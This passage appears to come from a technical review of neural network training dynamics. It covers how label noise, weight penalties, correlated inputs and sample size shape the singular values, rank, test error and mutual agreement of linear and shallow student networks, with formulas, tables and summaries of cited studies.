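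The same equation explains why the rank is preserved. Its solution is Θ(t) = Θ(0)P(t), where P(t) is an invertible matrix, and multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank. With label noise, P(t) is also invertible at every finite time. The rank can therefore fall only in the limit t → ∞, as one or more singular values shrink towards zero without reaching it, as they do in a collapsing mode.

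In the running example, the determinant decays at the rate 20,000ηζ², compared with 200ηζ² for aligned noise of the same strength per pairing. If this decay were spread evenly over the 200 columns, each singular value of Θ would shrink at the rate 50ηζ² instead of ηζ²/2.

Varre and colleagues point out two limits of the theorem. The determinant goes to zero as soon as one singular value does, so the theorem shows only that at least one vanishes. It is also uninformative when the determinant starts at zero, which happens whenever the hidden layer has fewer than n + m units. The running example would need 200 hidden units, and its basic student has 100. Balanced layers also make the determinant start at zero, at any width, because their columns for the inputs and for the outputs span the same space, which has at most 100 dimensions here. The theorem therefore gives no information about the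 balanced student for which the collapse threshold was derived.

### How the layers share the map

Independent label noise also acts on the imbalance W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂. Once the missing noise factor is restored to the formula that Varre and colleagues print, the imbalance changes at the rate

ηζ²(nW₂ᵀW₂ − mW₁W₁ᵀ).

With as many outputs as inputs, this drives the whole imbalance matrix to zero at the rate ηζ²n. Autobalancing therefore still occurs without aligned noise, and it is a hundred times faster in the running example. With 100 inputs and 50 outputs, the imbalance stops changing only when W₁W₁ᵀ is, on average, twice W₂ᵀW₂, so the layers do not become balanced.

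Unequal noise across the outputs shifts the ratio further. *Learning the identity* (2026) trained networks with two inputs, two outputs and two residual layers, which add their output to their input, to compute the identity map. The label noise had variance ν in one output and 2 − ν in the other. The same noise calculation gives a² = νb² in the direction of the less noisy output, where a and b are the strengths of the first and second layers. Since ab = 1, the first layer should settle at ν^(1/4) and the second at ν^(−1/4), or 0.1 and 10 when ν = 0.0001.

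The measured singular values were close to these predictions, and closer at the smaller of two learning rates. At ν = 0 there is no finite solution, because the first layer would have to become singular while the second grew without bound, even though their product stays the same.

### The equation for single values

To see which singular values vanish, Varre and colleagues derived an equation for each squared singular value qᵢ of the first layer. It covers a student with one output, white inputs and no more hidden units than inputs. Let cᵢ be the output weight along the hidden direction that belongs to qᵢ, and yᵢ the target's component along the matching input direction. In ordinary training time, the change in qᵢ is the sum of four terms:

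| Term | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2√qᵢ cᵢ(yᵢ − √qᵢ cᵢ) dt | Fits the data |
| ηζ²ncᵢ² dt | Raises every value, because random kicks lengthen the weight vectors |
| ηζ² Σ (qᵢcⱼ² + qⱼcᵢ²)/(qᵢ − qⱼ) dt, over j ≠ i | Raises the larger value of each pair and lowers the smaller by the same amount |
| 2√(ηζ²qᵢ) cᵢ dBᵢ | Fluctuates at random and, through Itô's correction, pulls ln qᵢ down |

The third term, the repulsion, comes from noise that mixes two hidden directions, so noise confined to single modes cannot produce it. The fourth term is the counterpart of the geometric Brownian motion that causes collapse under aligned noise.

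These forces are easiest to add up for the smallest singular value when there are as many hidden units as inputs. In the equation for its logarithm, each noise term contributes a multiple of ηζ²c²/q. The multiple is +n for the second term in the table, at most −(n − 1) for the repulsion from the n − 1 larger values, and −2 for Itô's correction. The total is −1 or lower, so the noise always pulls the smallest value down.

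With fewer hidden units than inputs, fewer larger values push from above, so their count no longer guarantees a negative total. Varre and colleagues suggest tracking a power of q instead of its logarithm in that case. For two hidden units, more than three inputs, and noise without any data, they prove that the average of q^(−(n−3)/2) never rises for the larger value and never falls for the smaller one. The larger value thus tends to grow and the smaller to shrink.

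They left the complete solution of the general equation as an open problem. They also did not show that two singular values never meet, which matters because the equation holds only until the first meeting.

### What repulsion does to the student's own modes

With one output, the student's map has a single mode, so vanishing values of the first layer do not remove any mode from the map. The running example has 100 modes, and the same perturbation argument extends to it. For a square student with balanced layers, white inputs and independent label noise,

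d ln ŝᵢ = 2(rᵢ − ŝᵢ) dt + ηζ²[−1 + Σ (ŝᵢ + ŝⱼ)/(ŝᵢ − ŝⱼ)] dt + 2√(ηζ²) dBᵢ,

where the sum runs over all j ≠ i, and rᵢ is the strength of the data matrix along the student's own singular vectors. Aligned noise gives the same equation without the sum, and with rᵢ equal to the data's singular value s̃ᵢ.

Each fraction in the sum is above 1 if mode i is the stronger of the pair and below −1 if it is the weaker. The noise therefore changes the growth rates of 100 modes as follows, in units of ηζ²:

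| Label noise | Strongest mode | Weakest mode | Average over all modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the data | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Independent in every label | +98 or more | −100 or less | −1 |

Aligned noise shrinks every singular value by ηζ²/2, which matches the effect of a penalty on their sum. Independent noise produces the same average pull towards zero but distributes it very unevenly, so the match no longer holds. It pushes the strongest modes up, and at ηζ² = 0.01 it pulls the weakest mode down as hard as aligned noise would at ηζ² = 1.

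These growth rates alone do not determine the long-run singular values, because the noise also rotates the student's singular vectors away from the data's. This rotation lowers rᵢ and weakens the pull of the data on every mode. This case has no exact long-run distribution corresponding to the gamma distribution under aligned noise.

### Experiments with unstructured noise

Varre and colleagues' main simulation used 1,000 Gaussian examples with 5 inputs and 2 outputs. The student had 10 hidden units, more than the 7 that the determinant theorem requires, and its initial weights were independent Gaussians with variance 1. All curves are averages over 20 runs.

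The determinant stayed constant without label noise but went to zero with noise of variance 2. The three smallest of the first layer's five singular values kept their scale without noise, but with noise they all shrank towards zero. This left two, the same as the number of student outputs. The repulsion therefore had a stronger effect than the theorem guarantees.

When the network was trained with small batches and no added label noise, the singular values behaved as they had under label noise at a large learning rate of 0.1, and almost as under gradient flow at 0.005. In a classification task with two clusters of points, a large rate again drove the smallest singular value towards zero but had a weaker effect on the others. In a network with ReLU units, the smallest value fell much more slowly than in the linear network. On a poster, Varre and colleagues also show a ReLU student whose hidden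 units line up with the teacher's three units when label noise is present.

These experiments measured the hidden layer, not the test error. In a linear student, a first-layer direction that the output weights multiply by zero does not affect predictions, so removing it simplifies the weights without making the student more accurate.

*Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves that label noise drives the feature matrix of a nonlinear network with one hidden layer to rank one when the inputs have enough dimensions relative to the number of examples. The feature matrix is built from the feature vectors of all hidden neurons. In a simulation with 10 neurons and 3 examples in 3 dimensions, its second and third eigenvalues went to zero, as predicted.

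With 15 examples in 10 dimensions, a case the proof does not cover, the matrix kept a high rank. The neurons still moved towards one another under ordinary label noise, especially those already close. This resembles the merging of identical neurons that Chen and colleagues describe.

### One-way jumps in deeper networks

In a two-layer student trained with label noise, a collapsed mode always regrows when the learning rate falls far enough. Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, found that the loss of rank can be permanent in networks with at least three weight matrices and a penalty on the weights.

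Their loss adds κ times the sum of all squared weights. The cheapest way for L layers to represent a map is to give each layer an equal share. A mode of strength ŝ then has the factor ŝ^(1/L) in every layer, and the penalty becomes

κL Σᵢ ŝᵢ^(2/L).

For two layers this is 2κ times the sum of the singular values. For more layers the exponent is below 1, so the penalty rises steeply near zero and flattens out for strong modes. In the running example each mode separately minimises (s̃ − ŝ)²/2 + κLŝ^(2/L). With κ = 0.25, which at two layers is the penalty equivalent to label noise of ηζ² = 1, the results are:

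| Weight matrices | Penalty on one mode | Student value for s̃ = 4.25 | Student value for s̃ = 2.5 | No nonzero minimum for s̃ below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5ŝ | 3.75 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75ŝ^(2/3) | 3.93 | 2.11 | 1.04 |
| 4 | ŝ^(1/2) | 4.00 | 2.16 | 1.19 |

Depth thus reduces the shrinkage of strong modes and eliminates more of the weak ones. But with three or more layers, ŝ = 0 is a local minimum for every mode, including the strong ones, so training can get stuck there. In a three-layer student, the data term increases each factor f = ŝ^(1/3) at the rate f²(s̃ − ŝ), and the penalty shrinks it at the rate 2κf. When f is small, the penalty term is larger and f shrinks to zero. For s̃ = 2.5 and κ = 0.25, this happens below f ≈ 0.2, or ŝ ≈ 0.008, so a student that starts at ŝ = 0.001 never learns the teacher's mode. In a two-layer student, both rates are proportional to f, so the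 mode grows from any small positive start if s̃ exceeds 2κ.

Wang and Jacot study matrix completion, in which the network is trained on some entries of a matrix and must predict the rest. Each training step uses one observed entry, picked at random. The penalty prevents an exact fit, so the sampling noise never vanishes.

For every rank r, there is a region of weight space that contains the nearly balanced, bounded weights of approximate rank r or less. Stochastic gradient descent provably never leaves this region when the learning rate is small enough, and it provably enters the region eventually from any starting point.

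The proof that training enters the region considers a run of T steps in which every sampled entry comes from the same r columns of the matrix. The weights for all other columns receive no signal from the data during the run, so the penalty shrinks them to almost zero. The probability of such a run is at least (r/k)^T, where k is the smaller dimension of the matrix and T is of order 1/(κη). This probability is tiny but positive, so such a run eventually occurs if training never stops. The probability of leaving the region is zero, because near it the penalty outweighs the data in the weak directions.

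Wang and Jacot acknowledge that the waiting time in the theorem can be extremely long. The proof also assumes that samples are drawn independently. In practice, training shuffles the data and uses every entry once per pass, so the unlikely sequence of samples that produces a jump would have to occur within a single pass. The learning rates that the theorem allows shrink quickly with depth, but deeper networks jumped more readily in their experiments.

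Those experiments used a 2×2 matrix with rows (1, ∗) and (ε, 1), where the network has to fill in the entry marked ∗. Setting it to 1/ε makes the matrix rank one, but gradient descent almost always fills in a small number and ends at rank two.

At ε = 0.25, a three-layer network trained with a strong penalty and a high learning rate jumped to rank one around step 2,000. Wang and Jacot copied the network at several points in this run and continued training each copy with a weak penalty and a low learning rate. Copies made before the jump ended at rank two, while those made after it recovered the missing entry. At ε = 0.1, all five four-layer networks jumped within 5,000 steps, but none of the five three-layer networks did.

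The schedule resembles the learning rate drop that Chen and colleagues used, but here the noisy phase must also end before the student's rank falls too far. The student can enter a region of low rank but cannot leave it, so if the noisy phase never ends, the student's rank falls to one or zero, whatever the rank of the teacher.

### Noise that fades and noise that persists

Whether gradient noise can keep removing modes depends on whether it survives once the student has fitted its target. The source of the noise and the supply of data decide this:

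| Training | Student's target | Noise at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Small batches from a fixed set that the student can fit exactly | Data matrix | Fades to zero |
| Small batches from a fixed set with errors that no linear map can fit | Data matrix | Persists |
| Fresh label errors at every step | Data matrix | Persists |
| Small batches with a weight penalty | Data matrix, shrunk by the penalty | Persists |
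| A fresh example at every step, exact labels | Teacher | Fades to zero |
| A fresh example at every step, noisy labels | Teacher | Persists |

Varre and colleagues show that when the noise fades, the determinant they study shrinks by a total factor that depends on the loss summed over training. Slow or unstable training therefore simplifies the weights more, while training that converges quickly preserves most of the determinant's initial value.

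For example, a student with one input and one output might start at 0.001 and learn a teacher value of 2 with a learning rate of 0.01. If each step uses a fresh Gaussian example with an exact label, the student's parallelogram loses about 18% of its area over the whole of training. Label noise with ηζ² = 1 removes 63% of the remaining area in every unit of time, for as long as training continues.

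Corlouer and colleagues work with fresh examples. Under the assumptions of balanced layers and aligned modes, they derived the noise in a single mode for L layers. Its variance per unit of time is

(η/b) L² (2(s̄ − ŝ)² + σ²) ŝ^(4−4/L),

with batch size b and label noise variance σ². The first part comes from the gap between student and teacher and vanishes when the mode reaches the teacher's value. Without label noise, the random motion of a two-layer mode is greatest exactly halfway up, and that of a four-layer mode at 60% of the teacher's value. A peak in the noise thus announces that a mode is about to be learned. Measured noise followed the formula well, although real weights were only approximately balanced and aligned.

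### The pace and the order of learning

In experiments by Corlouer and colleagues, gradient noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the networks learned the teacher's modes. The default teacher was a 12×12 matrix with singular values 1, 0.7 and 0.4, and the learning rate was 0.005 with one example per step.

The equation for a two-layer mode explains why the order survives. Near zero, Itô's correction lowers the growth rate of ln ŝ from 2s̄ to

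2s̄ − (η/b)(2s̄² + σ²).

Label noise subtracts the same amount from every mode, so it cannot reorder them. The other part of the gradient noise slows strong modes more, but a stronger mode still grows faster than a weaker one as long as η/b times the sum of their singular values stays below 1. With the default settings, this product is 0.0085 for the two strongest modes.

The equation predicts the speed of training less accurately. In one experiment, actual training took about 200 units of time to learn all modes, while a simulation of the continuous equation with the same noise covariance took 30.

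Without label noise, each mode's distribution shrinks to a single point at the teacher's value. This is consistent with collapse, which is useful only when there are fixed label errors to remove. Assuming aligned modes also removes the repulsion from the equation, so the equation cannot show whether independent label noise would spread the modes apart.

Fresh data do not guarantee that a network's weights stay near zero in useless directions. *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks* (Demir and Doğan, 2026) studies a nonlinear student with one hidden layer whose teacher depends on only a few input directions. Each step moves all the neurons' weights along the same random input, by amounts that partly depend on the teacher's output, and these shared movements accumulate even in directions that carry no signal.

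In a network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, gradient noise increased the largest eigenvalue of the weights outside the teacher's directions from at most 4 at the start to about 63 after 2,000 examples, rather than causing these weights to collapse. In simulations, freezing these irrelevant directions gave a lower test error than training them.

### Above or below the teacher's value

For a two-layer mode with label noise, the point of zero drift that Corlouer and colleagues report lies above the target, but the mean lies below it. The same holds at any greater depth. The upward push from the product rule puts the point of zero drift above s̄ by

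½(L − 1)(η/b)σ² s̄^(1−2/L).

(Their printed formula has the exponent −2/L, because the upward push in their equation lacks a factor ŝ. The sign is the same.)

The pull back to s̄ also strengthens as ŝ grows, which lowers the mean. We can estimate this effect by expanding the pull Lŝ^(2−2/L)(s̄ − ŝ) to second order around s̄ and inserting the variance that Corlouer and colleagues derive, (ηL/2b)σ² s̄^(2−2/L). The second-order term lowers the mean by twice the distance that the point of zero drift lies above the teacher's value, so the mean lies below the teacher's value by that same distance.

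For two layers the distance is ησ²/(2b), which agrees with the exact solution for aligned label noise. For a single layer it is zero. Both effects are of the same order in the learning rate, so neither can be ignored just because the learning rate is small.

The experiments could not have revealed the difference, because with the default settings (label noise of variance 0.1 and two layers) the mean is 0.00025 below the teacher's value of 1, while the mode fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.022.

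Corlouer and colleagues also suspect that the distribution eventually shrinks to a single point even with label noise. This cannot happen with aligned noise in the two-layer solution, where the gamma distribution keeps a fixed width.

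## Correlated inputs and limited training examples (2017 to 2026)

Most of the formulas so far assume white inputs. Real inputs are correlated. Neighbouring pixels of a photograph tend to have similar values, and some combinations of inputs barely vary. Even independent random inputs look correlated in a small training set. Correlation slows learning along the weak input directions and amplifies data noise there. It can also hide a teacher's mode that had already appeared in the student's weights.

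### What changes without whitening

With correlated inputs, gradient descent depends on Σxx = XXᵀ as well as on

Σyx = W̄Σxx + EXᵀ,

and the singular values of Σyx alone no longer determine what the student learns.

Let q be an eigenvector of Σxx and λ its eigenvalue, which is the total squared strength of the training inputs along q. If each label error has variance σ², the noise in Σyx along q has variance σ²λ per output, and the signal there is λW̄q. A fully trained student divides both by λ:

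Ŵq = W̄q + noise of variance σ²/λ.

In a direction with λ = 0.01, the noise is ten times as large as with white inputs, while the teacher's part stays the same.

A one-layer student is still easy to solve, because Ŵq approaches its final value at the rate λ. It learns the weak directions last, and these are the noisiest. In a two-layer student, the update contains W₂W₁Σxx, and Σxx turns a mode's input direction ṽᵢ into a mixture of input directions unless ṽᵢ is an eigenvector of Σxx. Learning one mode then disturbs the others, so weights that start aligned with the modes do not stay aligned.

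### The peak in test error

Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, worked out the consequences for a student with one layer and one output. Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) published the final version under the same title. The teacher is a list of N random weights of variance σ_w², and the student sees P Gaussian examples, each about 1 in length. If the student starts at zero, its average squared error on new inputs, measured against the teacher's noise-free output, is the average over all directions q of

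σ_w² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))².

The first term is the part of the teacher that the student has not yet learned. The second is the noise it has learned, which ends at σ²/λ.

The eigenvalues depend on α = P/N, the ratio of examples to inputs. In large problems, the nonzero ones lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². With twice as many examples as inputs, they run from 0.17 to 5.8. With equally many, they reach down to zero, and the average of σ²/λ diverges. With fewer examples than inputs, some eigenvalues are exactly zero, and the student learns nothing in those directions, which Advani and colleagues call a frozen subspace. The nonzero eigenvalues move away from zero again as P falls further below N, which limits the noise. The fully trained student is therefore worst at P = N, the interpolation threshold, where it can just fit every example exactly. With several outputs, the peak in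 error stays at P = N, since each output has its own N weights.

Early stopping works well here because the harmful directions are also the slowest to learn. The best time to stop learning a single direction is ln(1 + λ·SNR)/λ, where SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio σ_w²/σ². For SNR = 5, this is 0.76 at λ = 4 and about 5 for very small λ. No single stopping time is best for all directions, but in Advani and colleagues' example, using one gave an error within 3% of the error from the best penalty on squared weights. No method does better than that penalty if the teacher, the inputs and the noise are all Gaussian.

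This teacher differs from the low-rank one, for which early stopping barely helped a one-layer student. Its single random output has no weak noise modes to leave out, so the benefit of early stopping here comes entirely from unequal input directions.

The initial weights also have to be small. With fewer examples than inputs, training never changes the weights in the frozen subspace, so their random initial values add to the test error.

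Advani and colleagues also trained nonlinear students on 300 noisy examples from a teacher with 30 hidden units. They fixed the students' first layer at random weights and trained only the output weights. After long training, the error peaked near 300 hidden units, where the number of trainable weights equals the number of examples. With early stopping, the error kept falling as the students got larger, up to the largest size of 16,326 hidden units.

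### White inputs with more or fewer examples

Lampinen and Ganguli kept the inputs as white as possible and varied only the number of examples. When α is above 1, the signal in Σyx grows by a factor of α, but the noise grows only by √α. Training therefore behaves as if the teacher's singular value were √α times larger, and it runs α times faster. In the running example, 400 examples give α = 4, so a teacher singular value of 2 has the same effect as a value of 4.

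When α is below 1, the training inputs span only P of the N input directions, so the data contain only the part of the teacher's input direction v that lies in their span. That part has length √α, which reduces the signal to √α·s̄. The inflation and overlap formulas then apply with α in place of the ratio of outputs to inputs. The student does not learn the rest of v, which gives the overlap another factor of √α.

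The printed test-error formula leaves out this last factor. For a noise-free teacher and half as many examples as input dimensions, it gives a final error of 0.09. The correct value is 0.5, because the training data capture only half of v's squared length.

The table applies these rules to the running example. The last column replaces the white inputs with independent Gaussian ones of the same average size and uses the σ²/λ formula for each output.

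| Examples | White inputs, only the teacher's mode at its best strength | White inputs, fully trained | Gaussian inputs, fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.80 | 13 | 26 |
| 90 | 0.51 | 23 | 250 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 25 | no finite average |
| 110 | 0.40 | 23 | 278 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 400 | 0.12 | 6.3 | 8.4 |

With 100 Gaussian examples, the error is typically in the thousands. As the number of examples grows, the lowest achievable error falls steadily, while the fully trained error rises and then falls. Lampinen and Ganguli found the same pattern in simulations. Their students trained on Gaussian inputs had a slightly higher best-stopped error than those trained on orthogonal inputs, but the two errors were strongly correlated.

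Whitening a Gaussian training set does not remove the peak. The fully trained student makes the same predictions with or without whitening, and whitening stretches new inputs along the directions that the training set barely covered. The white-input results therefore describe whitened data well only when there are many more examples than input dimensions.

### A signal that appears and disappears

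With white inputs, a teacher mode that has separated from the noise bulk stays separate. Coeurdoux and colleagues showed that it can return to the bulk when input variance differs across directions. They studied a one-layer student with equal numbers of inputs and outputs and a teacher θvvᵀ, which has a single mode of strength θ with input and output direction v. The singular values of X are 1 in half of the input directions and 0.1 in the other half.

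Along a direction where X has singular value x, the student has learned a fraction 1 − e^(−x²t) of the teacher by time t. The noise it has learned there is (1 − e^(−x²t))/x times the fully learned noise of a white direction:

| Time | Strong half: teacher | Strong half: noise | Weak half: teacher | Weak half: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
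| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |

By time 10 the student has learned the strong half of the teacher's input direction almost completely, with moderate noise. It then learns the other half, but the noise there grows to ten times the noise in the strong half. The bulk of noise singular values widens until it includes the signal singular value.

To make the problem solvable, Coeurdoux and colleagues added the student's matrix to its transpose and tracked the eigenvalues of the sum. They computed the smallest θ at which an eigenvalue stands outside the bulk at each moment of training. With as many examples as inputs, this threshold first falls to 1.69 and then rises. Solving their equations for unlimited time gives a final threshold of about 6.6. A teacher of strength 6 is therefore visible only during a limited window. For white inputs the threshold falls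 steadily towards 0.71. (This is lower than the value of 1 for singular values, because adding the transpose doubles the symmetric teacher but raises the noise only by √2.)

They conjecture that three outcomes are possible: the signal never appears, it appears and stays, or it appears and later vanishes. This is unproved in general, but an expansion for nearly white inputs supports it, because the threshold only falls for such inputs, and the signal can appear and later vanish only when the inputs are uneven enough.

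The window begins and ends for different reasons. The student's initial random weights are about as large as the noise, and they hide the signal until training has erased enough of them. With white inputs and initial weights of zero, the threshold would be 0.71 from the start of training. The signal later disappears because the inputs are uneven, and smaller initial weights would not prevent this.

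Inside the window, the squared cosine between the outlying eigenvector and v rises to a maximum and then returns to zero. Coeurdoux and colleagues define the best stopping time as the time of this maximum. They do not derive the test error from the squared cosine, so the stopping time with the lowest test error may differ.

After long training, the teacher signal is no longer visible in the spectrum of the student's weights, but it can still be recovered if the training inputs are available. Multiplying the fully trained student by the square root of XXᵀ makes the noise white again and leaves a teacher mode of strength 0.71θ. This exceeds the white-input threshold of 1 when θ is above about 1.41.

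Simulations suggest that the window does not require exactly two input strengths. When the singular values of X followed a power law between 0.1 and 5, signals of strength 2 and 3 appeared and then vanished, while one of strength 10 stayed. Scarce data raise the threshold because the random initial weights never decay in directions without examples. With one example per hundred inputs, the lowest threshold was about 41.

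In a two-layer network with tanh units, outliers aligned with the teacher appeared in both layers at about time 0.5 and were gone by time 20. In a small attention model, the value matrix showed the same temporary signal, but the outliers in the key matrix were no more aligned with the teacher than expected by chance. An outlying eigenvalue in a trained network therefore does not prove that the network has learned the signal.

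### Students with several layers

Correlated inputs are harder to analyse when the layers multiply one another, but a single output simplifies the problem. Advani and colleagues found that, with a single output and a suitable initialisation, the whole map keeps the form u(t)z(t)Vᵀ during training. Here V holds the eigenvectors of Σxx, z has one number per input direction, and u is a single number they all share. The directions affect one another only through u. Because u is small at first, learning begins with a plateau, after which the strong input directions are learned first, as in a one-layer student. Simulations from small random weights closely matched this reduced description.

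Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae (2026), in *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics*, studied two-layer students whose inputs vary much more along a few directions than along the rest. The correlation between inputs and outputs governs an early phase of learning, and the other main directions of the inputs govern a later one. Test error is lower when the directions of greatest input variation match the task more closely.

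In *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization*, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) dropped the assumptions of white inputs, balanced layers and small initial weights. They derived a closed set of equations for the training and test loss at every step, in the limit where the input dimension, number of examples and hidden width grow in fixed proportion. The test loss splits into a bias, a variance from limited width and a variance from limited data. Averaging the predictions of many students with different initial weights and training sets would remove both variances.

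In the four-hidden-layer example, students fitted small training sets faster, and after long training the test loss could rise to a peak as the number of examples grew. This peak disappeared when each step used a fresh batch. Small batches slowed the students down but left no permanent error as long as training was stable. Wider students did better throughout training in the parameterisation that keeps the speed of feature learning independent of width. The aligned start does not reproduce this effect because it leaves out the random starting weights that cause the width variance.

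Input strengths that fall off as a power law slow training. If a student's weights barely move, its loss after t training steps falls as t^(−β), where a small β means a hard task. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that when β is below 1, the loss of very wide students whose features change falls as t^(−2β/(1+β)), whatever their depth. For β = 0.5, cutting the loss tenfold then takes about 32 times as many steps instead of 100 times.

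### Agreement between independently trained students

The teacher is unknown in practice, but anyone can train two students and compare them. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, asked whether two inputs that are close together in one student's hidden layer are also close in the other's. Their students were two-layer linear networks with one output, trained to the end on separate datasets from the same teacher. From a small start, such a hidden layer has only one active direction, so the comparison depends on the correlation ρ between the two students' directions:

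ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α above 1,

ρ = α·SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α below 1.

The correlation rises with SNR and drops to zero at α = 1, where noise dominates both students. At SNR = 5, it is 0.36 for α = 0.5 and 0.83 for α = 2. The factor α in the second formula follows if the two input sets are independent and therefore span different subspaces, as in the simulations. It does not follow from the theorem's assumption that both training sets have the same input eigenvectors.

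Overlap, by contrast, compares a student or the data with the teacher. When the students have independent training sets, the two quantities are closely related, because the students' errors are unrelated and the students agree only on what they learned from the teacher. In this one-output problem, ρ equals the squared cosine between either student's map and the teacher. This relation no longer holds if the students share their training data. Two full-width students trained to the end on the running example's noisy data learn the same map and so agree perfectly, although their strongest mode has an overlap of only 0.75 with the teacher.

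Umar and Laio conclude that better alignment does not imply a lower test error, partly because they do not divide the error by the teacher's squared size. At α = 2, learned noise causes an error of σ² regardless of the teacher's strength, but ρ rises from 0.5 at SNR = 1 to 0.83 at SNR = 5. Dividing by the teacher's squared size gives relative errors of 1 and 0.2. For every α above 1, this relative error determines ρ exactly.

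Below the interpolation threshold, a student with higher ρ can also have higher error. For SNR = 5, a student with α = 0.8 has a relative error of 1.0 and ρ = 0.40, while one with α = 0.1 has a relative error of 0.92 and ρ = 0.08. The student with more data has learned more of the teacher's direction, but also so much noise that its output is too large. If both outputs were scaled optimally, the errors would be 1 − ρ, or 0.60 and 0.92, and the student with more data would have the lower error.

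Nonlinear networks showed the same overall pattern. Umar and Laio trained pairs of convolutional networks on separate parts of CIFAR-10 with some labels randomised. More label noise reduced agreement between the two networks, and agreement was lowest near the interpolation threshold. In ReLU students trained on the linear teacher's data, agreement fell at the threshold but did not reach zero.

They also compared a linear student with a ReLU student trained on the same data. The linear student usually had the lower test error, as expected with a linear teacher. Yet distances in the ReLU student's hidden layer predicted those in the linear student's better than the reverse. Umar and Laio attribute this to the greater expressive power of nonlinear networks. Another possible explanation is that the linear student's hidden layer has only one active direction, and one number per input gives little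 information about distances in a richer layer.
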